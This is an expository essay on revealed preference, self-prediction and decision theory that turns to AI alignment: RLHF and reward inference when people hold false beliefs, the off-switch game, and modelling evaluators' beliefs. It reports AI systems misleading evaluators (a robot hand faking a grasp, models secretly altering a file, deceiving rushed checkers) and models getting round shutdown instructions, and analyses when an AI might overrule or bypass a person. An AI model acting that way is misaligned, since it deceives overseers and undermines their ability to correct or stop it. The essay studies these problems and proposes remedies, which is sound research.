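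A defender of revealed preference can reply that the economist has described Ann's options badly by calling them a deer and a hare. She believed she was choosing between a 50 percent chance of a deer and a certain hare, and her choice does reveal which of these she prefers. The economist must mention her beliefs when he describes her options, but a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern of choices among options described this way. He can also measure her payoffs outside the game, using lotteries with known odds, and then use them to predict what she will do in the hunt. This prediction isn't circular, because he didn't infer the payoffs from the choice he is predicting.

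This seems a good reply to the charge that game theory would have nothing left to do. But it means giving up the more ambitious idea that choices alone could define everything, since the economist needs some account of what Ann believes before he can say what she was choosing between. He also has to assume that she values a deer won in a lottery as much as one caught with Bob.

### Beliefs derived from the choices they should explain

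Larrouy and Lecouteux make a related criticism of epistemic game theory, which studies what players must know or believe for a given result to follow. They say that a theory of rational choice should begin with the player's beliefs, explain how she chooses given those beliefs, and only then work out the result. In their view, epistemic game theorists instead start with an equilibrium and then construct beliefs that would make it rational for each player to choose her part in it.

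Their example is a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. Two stag hunters get 3 each, and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. A theorist can explain two stag hunters by giving each a high p, or two hare hunters by giving each a low one. Neither explanation helps Ann, who has to choose and wants to know what to expect of Bob.

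Aumann and Brandenburger, whose theorems belong to this branch, would accept much of this criticism. They describe their system of beliefs as a language for talking about games and say that it doesn't suggest actions to the players. Their theorems instead identify which beliefs would guarantee an equilibrium. The criticism does apply to anyone who claims that the constructed beliefs explain why people played as they did.

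Larrouy and Lecouteux want to replace these beliefs with ones that come from psychology. They suggest that Ann predicts Bob by imagining herself in his place, and so attributes her own state of mind to him. Suppose she is torn between going for the best result and playing safe, and doesn't know which feeling will win. If she finds herself choosing Stag, she may conclude that she was in an optimistic mood and that Bob, who is much like her, probably was too. If she finds herself choosing Hare, she concludes the opposite. She therefore expects both of them to hunt stag, with some probability α, or both to hunt hare, with probability 1 − α.

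Ann's action is evidence about Bob, although she knows that it doesn't affect him. If she expects him to match her, Stag is worth 3 and Hare is worth 1, so she hunts stag. The inference is weaker if she can notice her mood before she acts, because she then already knows that she is optimistic and learns nothing more about Bob from hunting the stag. The belief is also unusual because, since Ann expects Bob to match her, α is the probability she assigns, before choosing, to hunting the stag herself.

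### Actions as predictions

Beliefs about one's own actions play a much larger part in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that builds on predictive processing. Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview, Kulveit gives the example of picking up a cup of tea. He believes he will be holding the cup in a few seconds, but his hand is empty, so the prediction doesn't match what he feels. He could drop the prediction, or he could reach for the cup and make it true. According to active inference, the second process is what we call acting.

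*On Goal-Models* by Ngo describes predictive processing as treating both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict observations, and goals mainly "predict" actions. The quotation marks are Ngo's, and they are apt because the brain may use the same machinery to control the arm as to predict the weather without the control signal being a belief. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, compares the room's temperature with that number and switches on the heating when the room is colder. The number plays the same part as Kulveit's prediction about the tea, but we wouldn't say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20 degrees, because a thermometer reading of 15 doesn't change the setting.

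Beliefs and actions differ in how they respond to evidence. Ann should drop her belief that it will rain when the sky clears. But a signal that moves her arm has to persist despite evidence that her arm is still at her side, or she would never move it. A theorist who treats actions as beliefs therefore needs to explain when a person may keep a belief that doesn't yet fit the facts.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

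Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, gives an exact answer. It applies to beliefs that affect whether they come true, such as a jumper's confidence that she will clear a ditch. Ordinary decision theory starts with a set of probabilities. FixDT starts with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities the person might settle on and returns the probabilities that would be correct if she did. She then follows two rules:

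- Her probabilities must be a fixed point, which means that b(s) = s. She may not hold a belief that would make itself false.
- Among the fixed points, she picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose that s is Ann's probability that she will hunt the stag, and that her body responds to it according to

b(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

If she is sure that she will hunt the stag, she does, and if she is sure that she won't, she doesn't. A belief of 0.6 would make the true chance 0.69, so she can't settle on 0.6. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If she also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will hunt the stag, they compare as follows:

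| Ann's belief that she will hunt the stag | What she does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hunts hare | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | either, with equal chance | 3.1 |
| 1 | hunts stag | 3.2 |

A player in a stag hunt chooses to believe that she will hunt the stag, and this belief causes her to hunt it. The result is the same as with an ordinary best response, but the theory needs no separate list of actions. Her actions are the parts of the world that respond to her beliefs.

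Some functions have no fixed point. If Ann always did the opposite of what she thought she was more likely to do, no belief about her own choice would be correct. FixDT avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, so that small changes in belief have small effects. If Ann's behavior changed slightly less abruptly with her belief, she would have a fixed point near 0.5.

A more serious problem is that Ann may not be able to learn what she controls. Suppose she also considers a more pessimistic account of herself, in which the true chance that she hunts the stag is always half the probability she assigns to it. If she gives the two accounts equal weight, the only fixed point of the mixture is 0, so she expects to hunt hare, and she does. Both accounts predicted this, so the result gives her no reason to trust the pessimistic one less, and she may never discover that she could have hunted the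 stag.

She can learn about some fixed points from experience. When s is a little below 1, her body behaves as if s were even closer to 1, so what she observes moves her belief towards 1. When s is a little above 0.5, her behaviour moves it further from 0.5. From 0.6 it goes to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. She can therefore reach 0 or 1 by learning, but not 0.5. That does no harm in this example, but the fixed points a person can learn are not guaranteed to be good ones. A news channel that honestly forecasts bank failures might find that each forecast frightens customers and causes slightly more failures than it predicted. If the channel keeps correcting its forecasts upwards, it will help cause the disaster it reports.

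The channel could deliberately report 10 percent fewer failures than it expects. This resembles active inference, which biases predictions towards success. But the reported numbers would no longer be the channel's honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed the bias would add the 10 percent back. The bias could instead be in Ann's body, with her muscles turning a weak expectation of a good action into a strong movement. Her muscles would then have to distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the choice that FixDT was supposed to explain would happen in her muscles.

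### Goals as raised beliefs

Active inference treats a goal as a belief that a person holds at an artificially high level. A race shows how this is supposed to produce an action. Suppose that a runner believes the following:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chance of winning if she doesn't | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of winning | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chance that she trains | 0.25 | 0.75 |

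The numbers in the first column are consistent, because 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. She wants to win, so she raises her belief that she will win to 0.28 and holds it there. If her beliefs about how much training helps stay the same, her beliefs become consistent again only if her belief that she will train rises to 0.75. Training is up to her, so holding this belief makes it true, and she has moved towards her goal without calculating which action is best.

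However, someone who wants to win and has no reason not to train should train for certain. The 0.75 chance that she trains follows from fixing her belief in winning at 0.28, which is an arbitrary choice. A higher number can also make her beliefs inconsistent. Even certain training gives her only a 0.36 chance of winning, so a fixed belief of 0.5 would require a 144 percent chance that she trains. To make her beliefs consistent, she would have to change something else. For example, her wish to win might lead her to overestimate how well training works.

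The belief webs framework is meant to keep the idea and avoid both problems. It replaces the fixed goal with a weak upward pull on the belief in winning. Evidence from past races keeps the two conditional chances nearly fixed, but her belief about training is free to move because any value of it would come true. Even a very weak pull can therefore move that belief most of the way to 1 and leave her other beliefs almost unchanged. A perfectly rational person is the limiting case in which the pull is as weak as possible. The proposal is still informal, and it is not clear that a person whose beliefs move gradually would reach the best fixed point instead of stopping at a worse one nearby.

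Critics of belief webs object that beliefs affect the world only through actions. This is true by definition if a belief is something internal and an action is any route by which a person affects what is outside her. Suppose Ann's confidence shows in her face and persuades Bob to join the hunt. On this definition her expression is an action, even though she didn't choose it and may not know about it. If only things done on purpose count as actions, her belief affected Bob without any action on her part. The objection does show that the theory needs an account of what mechanism connects beliefs to bodily movement and when it fails, since a belief about training doesn't move anyone's legs without such a mechanism.

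### Can people predict a choice while making it?

All of these proposals require Ann to assign a probability to her own action before she acts. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is possible. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi among those who say a person can't assign a probability to an option while deciding whether to take it, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who say she can.

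Spohn's betting argument starts from the idea that we can measure a person's degree of belief by the odds they will accept. Suppose Ann is choosing between red and white wine, and red is worth $2 more to her. Someone offers her a bet that she will order white. If winning would bring her $3, she should take the bet and order white, whether the stake is one cent or $100, because she can make sure she wins. If winning would bring her only $1, she should refuse, again whatever the stake. Since the odds don't affect her decision, her response shows how much she prefers red, but not how likely she thought she was to order it.

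*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* finds that Spohn and Levi are right if we define degrees of belief as Ramsey does, but that we can easily extend the definition so that they are wrong. It is therefore hard to hold both that believing is being ready to bet and that choosing is a kind of believing, because the first implies that Ann has no belief about the choice she is making and the second implies that she must have one.

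Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the definition. He is highly confident each night that he will fall asleep. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. A bet on one's own choice also changes the confidence it is supposed to measure. He adds that people plainly can compare how likely their options are. A diner who is still deciding thinks she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a glass of petrol.

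Levi's best-known argument concerns what a rational person could learn from such probabilities:

1. A rational person who assigns probabilities to her options must be certain that she will choose rationally.
2. She therefore rules out every option that isn't rational.
3. The options she still considers open are then all rational ones.
4. Her standards of rationality have nothing left to exclude, so they are useless to her.

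Hájek replies that a rational person need not be certain of her own rationality, since she has probably seen herself make bad choices. Even if she were certain she would choose well, she might not yet know which choice that would be. She has to deliberate to find out, and until she finishes, some bad options remain possible as far as she knows.

Spohn also argues that probabilities for one's own acts play no part in a decision, since a person picks the option she likes best. Hájek points to a theory by Brian Skyrms in which deliberating consists of revising these probabilities. Suppose Ann is undecided and starts with a 0.5 probability of hunting the stag. If she puts p at 0.8, her expected payoff is 3.1, the average of 3.2 for Stag and 3 for Hare. Stag is better than this average, so she raises her probability of choosing it, and she repeats the process until that probability is practically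 1.

In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova answers that Hájek has overlooked the most plausible version of the view he attacks and the best argument for it. Her version concerns whether a deliberating person may take account of evidence about what she is likely to do, which is not quite the same as whether she has a probability for what she will do. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend Levi and Spohn more modestly. They compare Ann to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The board showed a time before and will show one again, but it shows none now. Similarly, a detective who was 75 percent sure that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence is between opinions. We could say she still has her old 75 percent on file. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about whether to call such a record a degree of belief.

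They are probably right that part of it is verbal, but it is still unclear what Ann can do with the number. *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* considers someone deciding whether to get up, who judges that she will probably stay in bed. If she takes this as a reason to get up and decides to, it is no longer true that she will probably stay in bed, so she loses her reason. The prediction can't support staying in bed either, since she can make it false whenever she likes by deciding to get up. So Hájek can be right that she has a probability for what she will do, and Spohn can be right that it gives her no reason to choose one way or the other.

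### Procrastination and weakness of will

Suppose Ann has an essay to write. On Sunday she thinks it would be best to start on Monday, and on Monday she still thinks so but watches television instead. A theorist who defines preferences by choices has to say that on Monday she preferred television. He can notice that her preferences seem to change, for instance if she pays a friend on Sunday to take the television away and tries to get it back on Monday. But he can't describe her watching television as a failure to do what she thought best, because her choice is his only evidence of what she thought best.

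White points out that Levi and Spohn's argument covers only the decision a person is making at the time. It therefore allows Ann to think on Sunday that there is an 80 percent chance she will waste Monday, which is a good reason to call her friend. By their argument, she should no longer hold that estimate on Monday, while she is deciding. Hájek would let her keep it. On his view, she can rationally judge that writing is best and still doubt that she will do it, because her past gives her good reason for doubt.

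In the theories that treat actions as beliefs, Ann doesn't write because she expects not to, and her expectation turns out to be correct. Knowing that writing would be better doesn't help unless she also comes to believe that she is someone who does what she thinks best. Supporters of belief webs say that this is why people care so much about how they see themselves. A former alcoholic who celebrates each year of sobriety strengthens the expectation that keeps him sober. Under strict FixDT, Ann would choose to write if she recognised writing as a fixed point. She could procrastinate only if she were wrong about what she could do, and many procrastinators don't seem to be wrong about that.

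Other people expect to act and then don't. Someone may sincerely believe on Sunday that he will go to the beach the next evening, and then not feel like it on Monday. If his belief were the action, or reliably produced it, he would have gone. A defender of the view could reply that the man's expectation had faded by Monday evening. That may be true, but the defender needs evidence of it besides the man's staying home, because otherwise "expecting to go" would just mean going.

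White mainly asks how far people may rely on predictions of their own bad behaviour. In one of his examples, you could phone your mother on Mother's Day or email her, but you know that you will probably say something cruel if you phone. If a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −20 and an email 2, calling is better only when the chance of cruelty is below about 27 percent. The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that relying on such a prediction evades responsibility, because you treat your future words as if they were not up to you. White answers that you can admit that the words will be your own choice and still doubt that a decision made now will control them.

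But the same arithmetic can also justify acts that it shouldn't. A man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet expects to give up within days, so he decides he may as well have the extra-cheese pizza now. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to betray his friend eventually, so he decides he might as well do it today, when it would make him popular. White thinks that both are giving in to a temptation they had already judged too weak to justify the act, whereas the person who sends the email is trying to limit the harm her temper would do. On this view, Ann may use her prediction about Monday as a reason to have the television taken away, but not as a reason to start watching it on Sunday night.

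## What goes wrong when an AI infers what people want but not what they believe?

Suppose Ann has an AI assistant that watches her hunt and learns what she likes. The other hunters go for the stag 90 percent of the time, but Ann thinks the chance is only 50 percent, so she hunts hare. The assistant knows the true figure and assumes that Ann does too. It also knows that she values a share of the stag at 4 and catching nothing at 0, so it calculates that hunting stag has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for her. Since she chose hare instead, the assistant concludes that a hare is worth at least 3.6 to her, when it is worth 3.

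Ann then learns how reliable the others are and would rather hunt the stag. The assistant still gives her the hare because it mistook her false belief about other people for a preference for hare. This lowers her payoff by an average of 0.6 per hunt.

More data can make this worse. Suppose the assistant offers Ann hares of different sizes, and she values each kilo at 1. She switches from Stag to Hare at 2 kilos, because she expects only 0.5 × 4 = 2 from the stag. The assistant concludes that a 2-kilo hare is worth 3.6 to her, or 1.8 per kilo, which makes a 3-kilo hare worth 5.4. That is more than 4, her share of the stag, so the assistant would give her the hare even if the others were certain to turn up.

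Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. If the assistant assumes that Ann follows the logit rule with λ = 1, it expects her to choose a hare worth 3 about 35 percent of the time. It could dismiss one such choice as a slip, but the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 32,000. A false belief pushes every choice in the same direction, so random error is a poor explanation for those choices.

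An assistant that knew Ann's p was 0.5 would conclude only that a hare is worth at least 2 to her. The assistant still wouldn't know what she would want if she were better informed, so it would have a reason to ask her.

### Where reward inference and RLHF assume accurate beliefs

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from her choices or feedback. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. A typical method has four steps:

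1. List the possible results of each option, and how likely they are.
2. Assume a rule, such as best response or the logit rule, that connects the person's values to her choices.
3. Find the values that make her observed choices most likely.
4. Act on those values.

The AI usually makes its assumption about belief at the first step, by using the true probabilities or its own estimates when it should use the person's.

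Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to an AI's own behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to a question, and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and developers later used it for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

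The reward model usually uses a logit rule. If it scores one answer at 2 and another at 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first 73 percent of the time. The standard version of the rule assumes that people judge only what actually happened, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) points out, but a person has to go by what she thinks happened.

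An early failure came in 2017, when researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball and appeared to be holding it, so the hand earned rewards for positions that fooled them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) connects this case to experiments with language models in 2024. In one, a model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. In another, models misled people who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

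Lang and colleagues analysed the general problem in 2024 and found that training an AI on feedback from people who see only part of the situation can lead it to make its work look better than it is. It can also lead the AI to waste effort showing evaluators that the work is good.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

The assistant might try to infer both Ann's beliefs and her values from her behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify both, even if the assistant knows what she would do in every possible situation.

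They describe a person by a reward, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. Ann's false belief about the other hunters is part of her planner. Very different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A share of the stag (4) more than a hare (3) | Best responds to a false belief |
| To do exactly what she does | Always chooses the best action |
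| To avoid doing what she does | Always chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |

Rescaling Ann's probabilities and values produced Dora, who was just as rational as Ann. Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume that the person is rational, so the assistant can't even tell whether Ann is trying to get what she wants or avoid it.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any such program can be used to compute Ann's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The shortest programs for the last three rows are close to this minimum length. A program for the second row, for example, needs only a description of what Ann does and a short instruction to treat it as what she wants.

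A program for the first row must also reproduce everything she does, and must specify which parts come from her values and which from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that this extra information makes the true account more complex than the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the assistant no reason to choose the true account.

The result still allows an AI to learn what people want, but only if someone supplies an assumption about how they choose, for example that people are usually right when they call one of their own choices a mistake. Asking Ann what she expected of Bob also requires an assumption. Her answer is behaviour too, so the assistant must assume that she is honest and knows what she expected.

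Later researchers mostly accepted this and looked for useful assumptions, and Dandekar and colleagues describe several attempts. Reddy and colleagues (2018) assumed that people act almost optimally given mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and estimated those beliefs from their actions. Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred both a person's values and her beliefs about how actions lead to results. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that irrationality can even help an AI infer what a person values if the AI models it correctly, because consistent mistakes can reveal things about her values that perfect choices would not.

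### The off-switch game

An AI that is uncertain about a person's values may have a reason to let her overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered an AI that shares the person's goals but isn't sure what they are. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let her decide.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to Ann and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. The table compares this AI with one that is certain the plan is worth 10, and certain for good reason:

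| | AI acts at once | AI asks Ann, who never errs | AI asks Ann, who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is certain** | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| **AI is uncertain** | 2 | 6 | 5 |

An AI that is unsure whether its plan is good should ask Ann, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. If the AI is already certain, it gains nothing by asking, and it expects a worse outcome from asking if Ann might make a mistake.

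*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version in which the AI learns the person's values from her choices. Asking is always at least as good as the alternatives if she never errs, but it is never best if she sometimes errs and the AI has no uncertainty. If she sometimes errs and the AI is uncertain, whether asking is best depends on how much she errs and how uncertain the AI is. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that worked from a single best estimate of the person's values never asked. When asking itself lowers the payoff, an AI with no uncertainty won't ask even a person who never errs.

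All these results assume that Ann knows what the plan is worth to her. She may not if the AI has seen something she hasn't. Garber and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking her.

For example, suppose an AI can buy Ann a coat for a trip. The AI knows whether the coat is light or heavy, and Ann knows whether her destination is hot or cold. All four combinations are equally likely, and not buying is worth 0:

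| | Hot destination | Cold destination |
|---|---|---|
| **Light coat** | 3 | −1 |
| **Heavy coat** | −5 | 5 |

The AI can ask "Shall I buy the coat?", but it can't describe the coat. If it always asks, Ann should say no before a hot trip and yes before a cold one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it instead buys light coats without asking and asks only about heavy ones, and Ann knows this is its policy, she can infer from the question that the coat is heavy. The average payoff then rises to 1.75, and no other policy does better. So under the best policy the AI sometimes doesn't ask Ann, even though it shares her values, she makes no errors, and she knows something that would improve the decision.

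If the AI could describe the coat before asking, the average payoff would be 2, and the AI would have no reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues found that letting a person and an AI exchange only limited messages can make the AI defer less often, even though it never lowers their expected payoff.

### Shared tastes and different beliefs

Ann and her assistant can also disagree about the facts. In a reply to Garber and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues note that an AI and a person with the same tastes may still make different decisions if they have different beliefs. They leave a full analysis to future work.

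The stag hunt shows how this weakens the case for deference. Suppose the assistant has learned that Ann values the outcomes at 4, 3 and 0, and it fully agrees with those values. It thinks Bob will hunt the stag with probability 0.9, while Ann still thinks the probability is 0.5. If it lets her decide, she hunts hare and gets 3. If it commits her to the stag, it expects her to get 3.6. The assistant is certain of her values, and she has reasoned correctly from her beliefs, but it expects her to do better if it overrules her.

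The assistant's own belief may also be false. If the true probability is 0.5, hunting the stag gets Ann only 2 on average. Suppose the assistant thinks its own figure is right with probability q and hers is right otherwise. Committing her to the stag is then worth 3.6q + 2(1 − q), which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.625. An AI that is overconfident about the facts can therefore overrule people even when it understands their values perfectly.

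Benavoli and colleagues suggest that an AI should learn one value for each action directly from a person's choices, instead of modeling beliefs and tastes separately. This avoids assuming that outcomes are worth the same in every state of the world, the assumption needed to rule out Dora. But it also builds Ann's false belief into the value of each action. The assistant would learn that she ranks Hare above Stag, and would have no basis for changing that ranking when she learns more about Bob, unless it had also seen how information changes her choices.

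### Crediting the behaviour that the evaluator saw

Lang and Forré propose a direct remedy for the robot hand case. If the AI knows the evaluator thought the hand was grasping the ball, it should treat her approval as approval of grasping, not of hovering in front of the ball.

In general, they describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The value of a behaviour to the evaluator is a sum over these features:

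- True value = the sum of (how strongly each feature is present × how much she likes it)
- Feedback = the sum of (how strongly she believes each feature is present × how much she likes it)

The AI works out how much she likes each feature from her feedback and her beliefs, then uses the result to calculate the true value of any behaviour. The following simplified version of one of their examples has an evaluator who values a working program at 3, simplicity at 1 and a security flaw at −10:

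| Program | What she believes | What is true | Her feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works, simple | works, simple | 4 | 4 |
| B | works | works, has a flaw | 3 | −7 |
| C | works, has a flaw | works, has a flaw | −7 | −7 |

She thought B was only a working program, so the AI learns from her rating of B that she values a working program at 3. It then learns from A that simplicity is worth 1 to her, and from C that a flaw is worth −10. It can now correct her rating of B from 3 to −7.

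An AI that assumes she noticed everything gets contradictory feedback, because B and C have the same features but very different ratings. If she misses nine flaws out of ten, working programs with flaws receive an average rating of (9 × 3 − 7) / 10 = 2, which makes them look acceptable. If the AI can also tell which flaws she tends to notice, it can get higher ratings by producing flaws she tends to miss. An AI with the belief model can learn how much she dislikes flaws from a single flaw that she notices.

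Without program C, the belief model can't help, because the evaluator would have given the same feedback on A and B if she liked security flaws. The AI could therefore infer a positive value for them. Lang and Forré call the remaining possibilities the ambiguity. It disappears if all sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree about the true value of every possible behaviour. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that this happens if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw. She needs to notice only some of the flaws.

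Prior knowledge can resolve some of the ambiguity about a person's values. In another example, an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, but only from below, so she can't tell some mirror-image positions apart. Her feedback would be the same if she liked the hand to press the button in one position and disliked it equally in the mirror image. If the AI can assume that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, it can rule out such preferences and infer her values correctly.

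In its basic form, the theory requires the AI to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present, and what she believes about them. It also assumes that her feedback is an exact number and that her values add up across features. A flaw therefore can't count as worse in a banking program than in a game unless the model treats the two as different features.

Lang and Forré partly relax this requirement by showing that the AI can use a broader model in place of the true one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the broader model has no ambiguity, the AI still infers the right values. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one and may have more, so the AI may need more varied feedback.

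To build such a model, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. One copy would process the full behaviour, and another would approximate what the evaluator believes. The second copy could be given only what she saw, be instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or come from an earlier, less capable stage of training. Developers would use her feedback to fit a simple reward model to the second copy's representations, then apply it to the first copy's. Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they note that instructing a model to imitate someone may change what it writes without changing its internal representations.

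A wrong belief model could also do harm. Suppose the evaluator of program B did notice the flaw but didn't mind because she planned to run the program once and delete it. An AI that thinks she missed the flaw will override a judgement she made knowingly. If the AI can attribute a false belief to her whenever her feedback is inconvenient, that feedback no longer constrains it. The AI therefore needs separate evidence of what she believed, such as whether she opened the file or what she said about it.

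### Beliefs about what the AI will be able to do

Evaluators may also have false beliefs about what will happen next. Dandekar and colleagues consider a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A labeller, who provides preferences for training, sees the car drive safely along a short stretch of each road. Whether she should prefer the cliff road depends on how well the car will drive after training. If she overestimates this, her preference may train a car that drives badly to take the cliff road.

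They compare three accounts of how people form preferences:

- On the standard account, labellers add up the rewards in each clip.
- On the regret account, they judge how good each action is, assuming that the AI acts perfectly afterwards.
- On the belief-based account, they judge how good each action is, assuming that the AI acts afterwards as they imagine it will.

In the simplest example, a safe action has a payoff of 0, while a risky one leads to a position where the AI will either win or lose the same amount. The labeller should prefer the risky action only if the AI will win more than half the time. She faces a choice like Ann's in the stag hunt, with the AI's future self in place of Bob.

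Training gives the best results when the labeller's beliefs reflect what the AI will be able to do after training, rather than what a perfect AI could do. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained AI's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 5 when γ = 0.9 and at most 50 when γ = 0.99, so the limit may not be very reassuring for long tasks. The proof assumes error-free preferences between single steps and an AI that learns each situation separately.

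They also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent took a random action some percentage of the time, and a simulated labeller had her own assumption about that percentage. The table gives the average reward after training:

| Labeller assumes | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0% random** | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
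| **10% random** | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| **30% random** | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| **50% random** | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents, though only narrowly for the one that acted randomly 30 percent of the time. For the agent that acted randomly 10 percent of the time, assuming it acted perfectly worked better than assuming the truth. So accurate assumptions generally helped in this simulation, but a smaller error was not always better than a larger one.

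To test whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for an experiment with a simulated car. One group first saw a video of the car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one clip was faster and the other more cautious.

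After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed 46 participants in each. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash has the stronger preference for caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other does. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them less so, or both.

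It is also less certain that beliefs about the car caused the difference. People who have just watched a crash may become more cautious about driving in general. The researchers asked participants what skills the car needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the safety expressed in their answers. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which suggests that it changed people's opinions of the car but doesn't show that those opinions changed their preferences. A fourth group that watched a crash with a human driver would help separate the two explanations.

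If the belief-based account is right, a reward model can make the same mistake as Ann's assistant. Suppose people prefer the long road because they think the car is clumsy. A reward model that doesn't account for this belief may treat their choice as a preference for long roads. The car would then keep taking them the long way even after it improves.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an AI's known limits and showing them examples of its current behaviour. The examples should be representative, because a developer who hides the AI's failures could steer labellers towards whatever preferences he wants.

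### Which alignment claims need a model of belief?

An AI that only has to predict people's choices doesn't need a model of their beliefs as long as those beliefs stay the same. Ann's assistant correctly predicts that she will hunt hare tomorrow, even though it doesn't know what she believes. But it needs to know her beliefs when it acts for her in new circumstances, or when it claims to know what she would want if she were better informed.

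RLHF also works without a belief model when people can check what matters to them. If someone asks for a joke and laughs at it, she is unlikely to be wrong about whether it amused her. Approval is the weakest evidence of what people want on tasks where the AI knows things they can't easily verify, which are also the tasks where they most need help.

Sometimes the AI can inform people before it learns from them. If the assistant first shows Ann how often the others hunt stag, and she believes it, her next choice will reflect a p of about 0.9, so the assistant doesn't need to work out what she used to think. This method is probably better where it is available, because it relies on her judgement instead of a theory about her errors. But she has to understand and trust the evidence, and the assistant has to find out whether she does.

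A belief model also can't correct every misreading of feedback. Benavoli and colleagues point out that RLHF usually forces people to choose between two answers even when they can't rank them. Someone torn between a kind answer and a frank one may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A reward model will treat this inconsistency as random error, even though she has no false beliefs. They recommend letting people say they can't compare the answers.

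The argument for deference in the off-switch game requires a model of the person's beliefs whenever the AI and the person have different information or opinions. Designers can avoid this requirement by making the AI follow a rule to obey shutdown commands instead of calculating whether to obey. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an AI should compare its options first by whether they comply with the command, and consider the task only to break ties. Adding a fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough, since eleven tasks worth 10 each would outweigh a bonus of 100. They cite an experiment in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes got round a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues don't yet know how to build their rule into a real system.

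An AI that followed this rule would stop when Ann told it to, even if it thought she was wrong about the facts, and it wouldn't need to know her reasons. But she will tell it to stop only if she thinks something is wrong, so an AI that kept bad news from her could obey every command and still make sure she rarely gave one. To prevent that, its designers would have to consider what she believes.

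## What happens to alignment claims when the assumed depth of human reasoning is wrong?

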